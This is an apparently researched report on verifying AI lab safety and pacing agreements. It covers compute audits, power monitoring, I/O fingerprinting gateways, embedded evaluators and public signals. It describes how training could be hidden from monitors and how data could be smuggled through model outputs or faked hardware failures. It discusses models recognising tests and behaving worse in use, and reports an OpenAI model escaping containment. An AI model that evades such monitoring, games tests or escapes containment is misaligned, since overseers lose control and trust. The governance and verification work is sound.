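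How the auditor draws the sample also matters. Imagine a log of ten million entries, one of which is a forbidden training run that used 5% of the chip-hours under a false label. A sample of 300 entries would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including it. If the auditor instead picks chip-hours at random and looks up the job each belongs to, 59 picks give a 95% chance of finding the run. It is therefore a good idea to choose the 30 published projects in proportion to compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it.

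The auditor must also recognise a false record when the sample includes one. If it recognises only half of the false records, the 95% chance of detection in the first example falls to 78%. To check a customer's request, the auditor can run the same input through the declared model and compare the answers. To check training, it can take two copies of a model saved at different points, repeat some of the training between them and see whether the first becomes close enough to the second. Code and data could be designed to fool these partial repeats, and Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an unsolved research problem. Repeating the computation cannot show whether a job was safety research, so somebody has to read the code and work out what it was for.

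Cryptography may eventually replace some of this repetition. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve that could let a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules. However, they would not rule out other work on other chips.

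### Work that was never logged

These probabilities apply only to what is in the log. If the lab never recorded the forbidden run, every entry can be true, and the auditor can check all ten million without finding anything.

The remedy is to check that logged and idle chip-hours add up to the fleet's total. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in a fortnight. If the log accounts for 31 million, the other 2.6 million should have been idle, and someone has to confirm this. In Dean and Larsen's example the idle share is 7%, slightly more than the whole 6% error. The total can also be wrong if the lab leaves out a rented cluster. Estimates from chip sales are too rough to reveal a gap of a few percent, so the auditor needs the lab's invoices and access to its sites, and could still miss undeclared sites.

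An auditor can check what a chip is doing by measuring its electric current, without relying on the lab's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a sensor clamped to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip, recording 23.4 hours of idling, serving and training. A detection program learned the pattern of current drawn during declared work and flagged anything different. It detected at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with serving, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

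The program also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for a single chip, but the same rate on 100,000 chips would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine signals from many chips. Kimpson's test model was tiny, with 168 million parameters. The method also depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. When the recordings included a little training, the monitor could miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

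A power meter for the whole site would be less intrusive. Large training runs repeat the same step, which gives their power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated power data and found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

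These results are more encouraging for a pause than for a cap, because power readings can't be used to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) draws a similar distinction between checking that chips only run approved models, which could support a coordinated pause, and checking that training stays within limits, which is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue.

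### Six layers of checks

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining them. They describe six layers of verification that governments could build, three based on technology and three on people. A complete version of any one layer should be able to verify compliance by itself. Using several makes a breach harder to hide because the layers are largely independent. If two layers would each miss a given breach 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would miss it only 4% of the time.

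| Layer | How it would work | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Nvidia's Confidential Computing on the H100 | Support for large training runs, and chips that a rival would trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Components already in use for other purposes | A finished device and a reliable analysis of its data |
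| Analogue sensors | Power readings check the total, and secure computers repeat samples of the work | Tests on single chips and simulations of whole sites | Tamper-proof equipment and trials in working data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches safely | Precedents, and methods ready to use | Evidence that insiders would come forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Precedents | A dependable way to tell who is lying |
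| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Working agencies | Evidence that other parties can check |

The chip features are commercially available but not yet ready for auditing frontier training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's version as the most relevant, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. A lab could use it to prove that it had run a safety test, or had stayed below a compute limit, without revealing its model. But current versions do not support work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

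Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around all three technological layers until research and equipment advance substantially. The layers based on people need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many employees know about a breach and how loyal those employees are. Two companies without government help would have at most the first five layers.

### Fingerprinting all the data that leaves a data centre

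*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), released in April by the University of Oxford's AI governance group, describes one version of the network tap in detail. The design puts the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world instead of between individual chips, since a hidden training run is of little use to a lab if nothing it produces can leave the building.

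The design relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. An inspector who has the hash therefore learns nothing useful about the data, but can later tell whether the lab has altered it.

Every data cable would run through a gateway. Network messages contain fields that a cheat could use to carry secret information, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Both sides help generate these numbers, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's. The gateway also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible. It then calculates hashes of the contents and passes only the hashes to the inspector, while the lab stores the data. Later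 the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the lab has to hand over the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the declared work and check that it produces exactly the same output.

Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any computing, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's electronics. This matters because hidden flaws in a chip can be extremely hard to find, and rival governments would suspect each other of planting them.

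The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Because of small rounding differences, repeating a request does not always give exactly the same text, so the inspector has to tolerate some deviation, and a cheat can hide information in it. The June version of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits for each word fragment the model writes. With 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 fragments a second, this comes to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case would defeat the purpose of the gateway. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of the leak, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large model.

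A lab could still send out roughly 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures. At that rate, getting a stolen model out would take millions of years, but a page of text describing a better training method would take about three weeks, or less with compression. So even a nearly perfect gateway would be better at containing a secret model than at containing what the lab had learned from it.

Nobody has yet validated the gateway on real hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Faster versions of the parts are already in use elsewhere, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design also assumes that guards and sensors stop data from leaving by any other route, such as a hidden radio.

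### What inspection gives away

The log that would let an auditor catch Lab B contains much of what Lab A would like to steal, including Lab B's code, datasets and the working notes of its AI agents. States face a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. When no arrangement does both, states may prefer to pay for an arms race.

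An article in War on the Rocks applies this to AI, and adds that an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and an AI race may offer no comparable reason for restraint. An inspector who learns how a data centre guards its models also learns something about how to steal them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses work by Vaynman and Volpe, who find the trade-off worst for technologies that are part of many other activities and whose permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart. AI chips fit both descriptions fairly well. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it makes an exception for superintelligence because it considers a race to build it self-defeating, and governments that share this view could accept more exposure.

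Two American labs have an easier problem than two nuclear powers because they can hire an auditor who sees the records under a duty of confidentiality and publishes only percentages, much as companies hire auditors for their accounts. Competitors might still infer, for instance, that sales were weak from a fall in the share of compute that serves customers. That seems to reveal little compared with handing over the code. But an American lab and a Chinese lab would each have much less reason to trust an auditor from the other's country.

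The technical reply is to check the data without showing it to the inspector. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those overcome in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can quickly close its gaps once they have the political will.

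Hashes, sealed checking facilities and cryptographic proofs are attempts at such confidential checks. They suit questions with an exact answer, such as whether a particular model produced a particular output, but are less suited to deciding whether a project was capabilities R&D, because that requires understanding the code. An AI model inside a sealed facility could read the code, but both sides would first have to trust its judgement.

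Switching the chips off would expose far less information than auditing what they run. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to require a shutdown, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The labs would then lose their customers' business as well as their research, so they would have a commercial reason to help finish the verification tools that would let them turn the chips back on.

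## Checking whether a lab follows its safety procedures

An auditor with a complete log of chip-hours can work out how much training Lab B did. The log is much less useful for checking whether Lab B properly tested the new model before its engineers started using it, and a safety standard consists mostly of duties like that one.

### Two rules at one lab

Suppose Lab B has agreed to use no more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP in any training run and to test every model thoroughly before internal use. On 1 March it finishes a run that used 64,000 H100s for 80 days. At 40% utilisation, the run used about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so an auditor who trusts the job records can confirm in an afternoon that Lab B stayed under the compute limit.

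The second rule is harder to check. Lab B's safety team spent four days running 200 tasks meant to reveal dangerous abilities, and the head of the team signed a report that found no serious concerns. The tasks came from last year's test set, because the new one needed another two weeks of work. On the third day an engineer connected the model to the lab's coding tool to see how it handled a real bug. In April Lab B trained the model for another week on the same chips and did not repeat the tests.

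Lab B could say, without lying, that its testing was thorough, that the engineer was helping to test the model rather than using it, and that the extra week did not produce a new model. A hostile rival could dispute all three claims and count three breaches.

| | Cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP per run | "Test every model thoroughly before internal use" |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the matter | One number in the job records | Test results, usage logs and an opinion about what "thorough" means |
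| Lab B's position | 10% below the cap | Disputed on three points |
| What a breach leaves behind | Extra chip-hours and electricity | Nothing, since the breach is work that nobody did |
| Keeping the rule in form only | Splitting one run into two | Running easy tests, or running good tests badly |
| Effect of better methods | The number stays the same, though it says less about danger | Last year's thorough test may be superficial today |
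| Checking a year later | Repeat samples of the training | Repeat the tests, if Lab B kept the exact version of the model |

Even a full set of tests uses too little computation for outsiders to detect. If the model has a trillion parameters, attempts each task ten times and writes a million tokens per attempt, the tests take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002% of the training run. Lab B's chips, power bill and cloud contract would look the same if it had skipped every test.

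The methods also change quickly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, six months after the previous report. A blog review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. A lab that promised in January to run those tests could keep its promise and still learn very little from them.

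A lab may not know that it has broken its own procedure. The same review mentions that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous content. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another lapse from the August report, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Outsiders know about both lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. Under an agreement, lapses like these would count as honest mistakes.

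### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

In 2026 the labs began to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares it to how regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why that is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a lab uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every use of it, which testing the model can't reveal. Models may also detect that they are being tested.

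Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

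One of those others is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and it is not obvious how that fits with financial independence. The announcement also says that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

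OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors also published accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the rest.

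| Assessor at OpenAI | Time | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | In phases | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitoring system | Sets its own priorities within that one run |
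| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | No end date given | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask all of them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

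Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

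These limits matter more for checking procedures than for checking models. Apollo can test a model for deception without talking to anyone. But it would need the safety team's messages, or a frank conversation with a team member, to find out whether the team had asked for two more weeks and a manager had refused. An employee will probably be less frank if Apollo has to name them to OpenAI first.

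### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is the most informative test of what outside review can establish. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

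Anthropic's argument is a chain of judgements, including that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that its safeguards are "likely" to contain most of the harm from what remains. None of these claims includes a figure that a reviewer could check by measurement.

The three METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

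That makes METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low less reassuring. If the risk is low because the models are too weak to do great harm, the conclusion no longer applies once a stronger model arrives, whether or not Anthropic's procedures have improved. If the methods could miss a higher risk, a finding of low risk is only modest evidence that the risk is low. A rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic's safety procedures work would learn from this review that METR was not relying on them.

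The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material that the public version omits. Some of the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed with the overall verdict. Anyone who had read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, which is one of the procedures a safety agreement would most likely cover.

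METR did this review before its staff had employee-like access. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the company's check. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing an unflattering review to be published, but a lab hiding a breach might have used the veto.

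Reviewers can also catch plain errors when they see the material behind a summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Here too, METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, but it accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

### What a rival can learn from the published result

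The first big assessment under closer access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

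Under an agreement, those other developers would also have the most interest in seeing that evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a rival has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much can depend on that judgement. It agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Suppose an agreement required labs to slow down at that threshold. If an evaluator thought it plausible that a rival had breached the agreement, Lab A could hardly accuse the rival on that basis, but it would have little reassurance that the rival was complying.

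Under Transluce's terms, a rival would learn even less. A rule about testing before internal use applies to unreleased models. If Transluce found that OpenAI had skipped the tests for such a model, it could not publish the finding while the model stayed internal. Transluce's full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no rival receives it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Labs find it very hard, for social and legal reasons, to exchange detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" labs' safety claims, because the claims are too general to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should first find out what the labs actually do, and shared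 standards can come later.

To verify an agreement between rivals, Lab A may only need an evaluator it trusts to report whether Lab B followed the procedure they both signed. The pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came fairly close to this arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so METR could compare the four competitors without showing any of them the others' secrets. However, METR was assessing risk, and the four companies had no common rules that it could have checked them against.

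### Four levels of assurance

A published verdict is more useful if readers know how thoroughly the auditor was able to investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

| Level | Available now? | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes, at the peak of current practice | Properties of a particular system, largely from information the company supplies | Whether the company as a whole follows its procedures |
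| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading labs | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Whether the company is hiding something important |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The same with fewer assumptions, across systems, processes and risks | Serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | What happens after the audit, unless monitoring continues |

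METR's October review, which relied on a document that Anthropic wrote, looks closest to AAL-1. Employee-like access should bring later assessments nearer to AAL-2. But secret defection is a form of deception, and only AAL-4 rules out deception, so an AAL-2 audit of Lab B can't assure Lab A that Lab B didn't fool its auditor. Audits below AAL-4 can still catch a careless lab and make it harder for a careful one to hide a breach.

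Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one fails. In the invented case, a clean report on Lab B's March tests should have lapsed when training resumed in April.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

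Volkswagen passed official emissions tests for years while breaking the rule they were meant to enforce. In 2008 it began selling diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. With the controls turned down, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation the US Environmental Protection Agency issued on 18 September 2015.

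The West Virginia University researchers who found the discrepancy were not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to measure what modern diesel cars emit in real driving. In 2013 they fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens met the limit in a regulator's laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

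The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars that December, but California's regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015, after they refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

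The equivalent of a road test for an AI lab is to compare how its models behave in everyday internal use, which Apollo plans to examine at OpenAI, with how they behave in tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A lab could therefore pass in good faith with a model that behaves worse in ordinary use.

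In other ways the comparison makes a lab's procedures look easier to check than they are. The researchers could get hold of a Volkswagen and test it on the road, but outsiders can't test Lab B's internal model. The emissions limit was a number, 0.07 grams per mile, so checking compliance didn't require interpreting a word like "thoroughly". The evidence also remained in every car for years, whereas if Lab B skips a test in March, its rivals have nothing to measure in June. Even with these advantages, outsiders took more than five years to publish the discrepancy and another sixteen months to get a confession.

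### Writing procedures that an outsider can check

After the scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, and from September 2017 the European Union required road tests for new models. Labs could similarly tighten their procedures. A rule that says "test every model thoroughly before internal use" might be changed to require a specified list of tests and 200 hours of work by outside testers before anyone outside the testing team sends the model a request. Further training that uses more than 1% of the original compute would count as creating a new model.

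This version settles two of the three disputes at Lab B. The engineer's experiment on day three was a breach, and the usage log would show it. The extra week in April used about 9% as much compute as the original run, so Lab B had to test again. Using the old test set would be a breach only if the list named the new one, and somebody would have to keep that list up to date.

Dated records make such a rule harder to evade. If Lab B sent its evaluator a hash of each day's test results, it could no longer write a report in June that was due in March and backdate it. The hashes would not show whether the tests were any good.

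Fixed tests let an evaluator compare labs, but a lab can train its models to pass them. Cotra writes that it is already hard to tell whether models score well on alignment benchmarks only because they were trained to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and keep labs from gaming them. An agreement could combine a public minimum with private tests that the evaluator changes every few months.

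Interviews can reveal why staff skipped a step. They can also help the evaluator detect a false account. For example, the evaluator can separately ask the head of testing and the engineer when people began to use the model, then compare their answers. This works much better if the evaluator can choose whom to interview.

Surprise inspections suit this kind of rule because a lab has far fewer models than log entries. Suppose Lab B puts 40 model versions into internal use in a year and skips the tests for four of them. An inspector who picks ten versions at random and can recognise a missing test has a 70% chance of finding at least one breach. With 20 versions, the chance is 95%. But Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond the agreed terms, which would warn OpenAI of the inspection. OpenAI can also refuse, although Transluce will publish which requests it refused. A team with standing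 access, like METR's at Anthropic, could more easily check a file without warning.

Precise rules risk turning auditing into what Brundage and colleagues call a checkbox exercise. Lab B might stop testing after the required 200 hours, even if it found something alarming in hour 199. Labs that distrust each other could therefore put only the precise minimum into the agreement, so that missing it counts as a breach, and have the evaluator publish a separate opinion on whether the testing was good enough. A bad opinion wouldn't prove a breach, but the other labs could learn from it where the minimum was too low.

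## Reading hiring, publication and release signals

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through recent American physics journals at the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything hitting them, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. The journals had nothing on fission, the splitting of atoms, and the leading researchers on the subject no longer seemed to be writing about it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

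Flyorov correctly inferred from the lack of fission papers in a library's journals that atomic bomb research was under way in secret. American physicists had been holding back such papers since 1940 under a voluntary arrangement with journal editors. His letter was not Moscow's first warning, since Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on atomic bomb research in 1941.

His inference was sound because he had good reason to expect papers. Physicists had published about a hundred on fission in 1939 alone. They worked at many universities and had no common reason to lose interest in the most exciting subject in their field. The war had moved many physicists to radar, which could explain a general decline in papers, but not why papers on fission disappeared while journals kept publishing on other subjects.

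Suppose a lab publishes an average of ten papers a year on pretraining, at irregular times. The chance that it publishes none in a given year is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. For a lab that averages one paper a year, the chance is 37%. The leading American labs are much closer to the second case, because they treat their training methods as trade secrets. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, he remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. A rival therefore learns little from finding no new OpenAI paper on pretraining, since that is normal for OpenAI.

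If DeepSeek stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence of a breach, because it has described its training methods in detailed papers. But a lab that stops publishing may have found something valuable that it wants to keep from competitors, which a safety agreement would probably allow. This signal is also slow, since the American papers stopped in 1940 and Flyorov did not notice until 1942. An agreement could speed up detection by requiring each lab to publish certain figures every month, so that outsiders would notice a missing update within days.

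### What a rival can see without access

The delays in this table are rough estimates, counted from the start of a breach.

| Signal | Breach it might show | Delay | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Recruiting for large training runs during a pause | None; they may come first | Replacing people who left, or preparing for the end of the pause |
| Staff moves | Training specialists gathering on an unnamed project | Weeks to months | Ordinary reorganisation, or better pay elsewhere |
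| Papers that stop | Secret work on a forbidden method | Many months | Commercial secrecy, or a method that failed |
| Product releases | A model too strong for the agreed limit | Months | Better methods within the limit |
| Prices | A sudden cut, made possible by a small model that learned from a stronger hidden one | Months | Cheaper chips or a price war |
| Usage limits | Chips moved from customers to a secret training run | Days to weeks | A surge in demand |
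| Benchmark jumps | Faster progress than the agreement allows | Months, usually at release | Better reinforcement learning, or practice on similar tasks |
| Statements to investors | More spending on compute than a paused lab needs | Up to about four months | New capacity for customers |

Of these signals, only job advertisements could precede a breach. But a lab that already trains frontier models doesn't need to recruit anyone to train another, and it can reassign its existing staff without advertising. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety-related work. A lab could move as many people in the other direction without advertising a job.

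Tighter usage limits would reveal a secret run only if the lab took the chips from its customers. The 2 × 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples would need only about 5% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A lab could take that many from its idle chips or from other research without customers noticing.

Investors get more reliable information, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading them. But a large American company has 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its report, so spending on the first day of the quarter may not appear for some 130 days, and then only as part of a total. The example run, at $280 million, would be about 2% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in an average quarter of 2026. Private labs don't have to publish such reports.

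### The slowdowns of 2026 as tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced slowdowns in 2026. We can ask what outsiders could have noticed on their own, though these announcements were not promises to rivals.

An OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also stopped evaluating these models and running them with tools, but ChatGPT and its developer service continued as normal, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September,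 during the pause.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had therefore lasted at most 11 days, and the public learned of its end 22 days later. In that time, a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used to train most of the models it released in 2026. If OpenAI had promised its rivals to stay paused until late October, they would have had no warning of the restart from public signals.

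OpenAI's first slowdown, in the summer, also became public because the company disclosed it. On 7 August it said it was pausing some internal work related to its coming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that work on products for customers also continued. Because so much work went on, an outside observer would have had little chance of noticing the pause.

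Anthropic's delay was even harder to see. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Labs don't normally announce when they will start such a run, so outsiders had no date to check against. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that customers could use the same models as before and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but outsiders can't tell from a missing product whether a lab is being careful, is behind schedule or is keeping the model for itself.

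Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised this problem within hours. One reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway, "as part of a natural cycle". Four days later, Anthropic published figures for a new internal model dated November. That fits Archimedes' suspicion and Amodei's account equally well, since Amodei had delayed only the next model.

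Another reader, Afterimage, doubted that Amodei would announce a mostly fake pause, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. The argument about incentives is reasonable, but it gives rivals little reassurance about those months, when they would most need it.

The press accounts of these slowdowns rely on the companies' own statements, and none cites outside evidence confirming the September pause or the November delay. METR's team at Anthropic could presumably settle whether the November delay happened from the job records, if it has access to them. From outside, the first clear sign might be the next model's release date, but even that would be weak evidence of a six-week delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, so the gaps between its releases already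 vary by about a month.

### How far releases lag behind internal models

Figures published by Anthropic and reported by 机器之心 show how much progress an outsider would have missed by watching only Anthropic's releases. A lower loss and a higher score on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, are better.

| Month in 2026 | Released model | Loss | AECI | Internal model's loss | Internal model's AECI |
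|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From August to November the released models gained 4.8 points on the index, while the internal models gained 10.5. The September internal model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's strongest released model in early December. In the chart's caption, Kaplan identifies the internal model with the lowest loss as the strongest one Anthropic uses in-house. If an agreement had limited what a lab could use for its own research, Fable 5.2 would have been the wrong model to test.

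Three months are too few to establish a trend. Part of the widening gap may also come from caution, since Anthropic held back some models that did not meet its safety standards. If an agreement led every lab to test its models longer before release, releases would become an even worse guide to the models labs had internally.

OpenAI has a similar gap. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. That difference is about ten weeks of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for the period since early 2026, or about 16 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Axios reported on 24 November that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders learned of these models from the labs' own figures and press reports, and could not have measured them by testing products.

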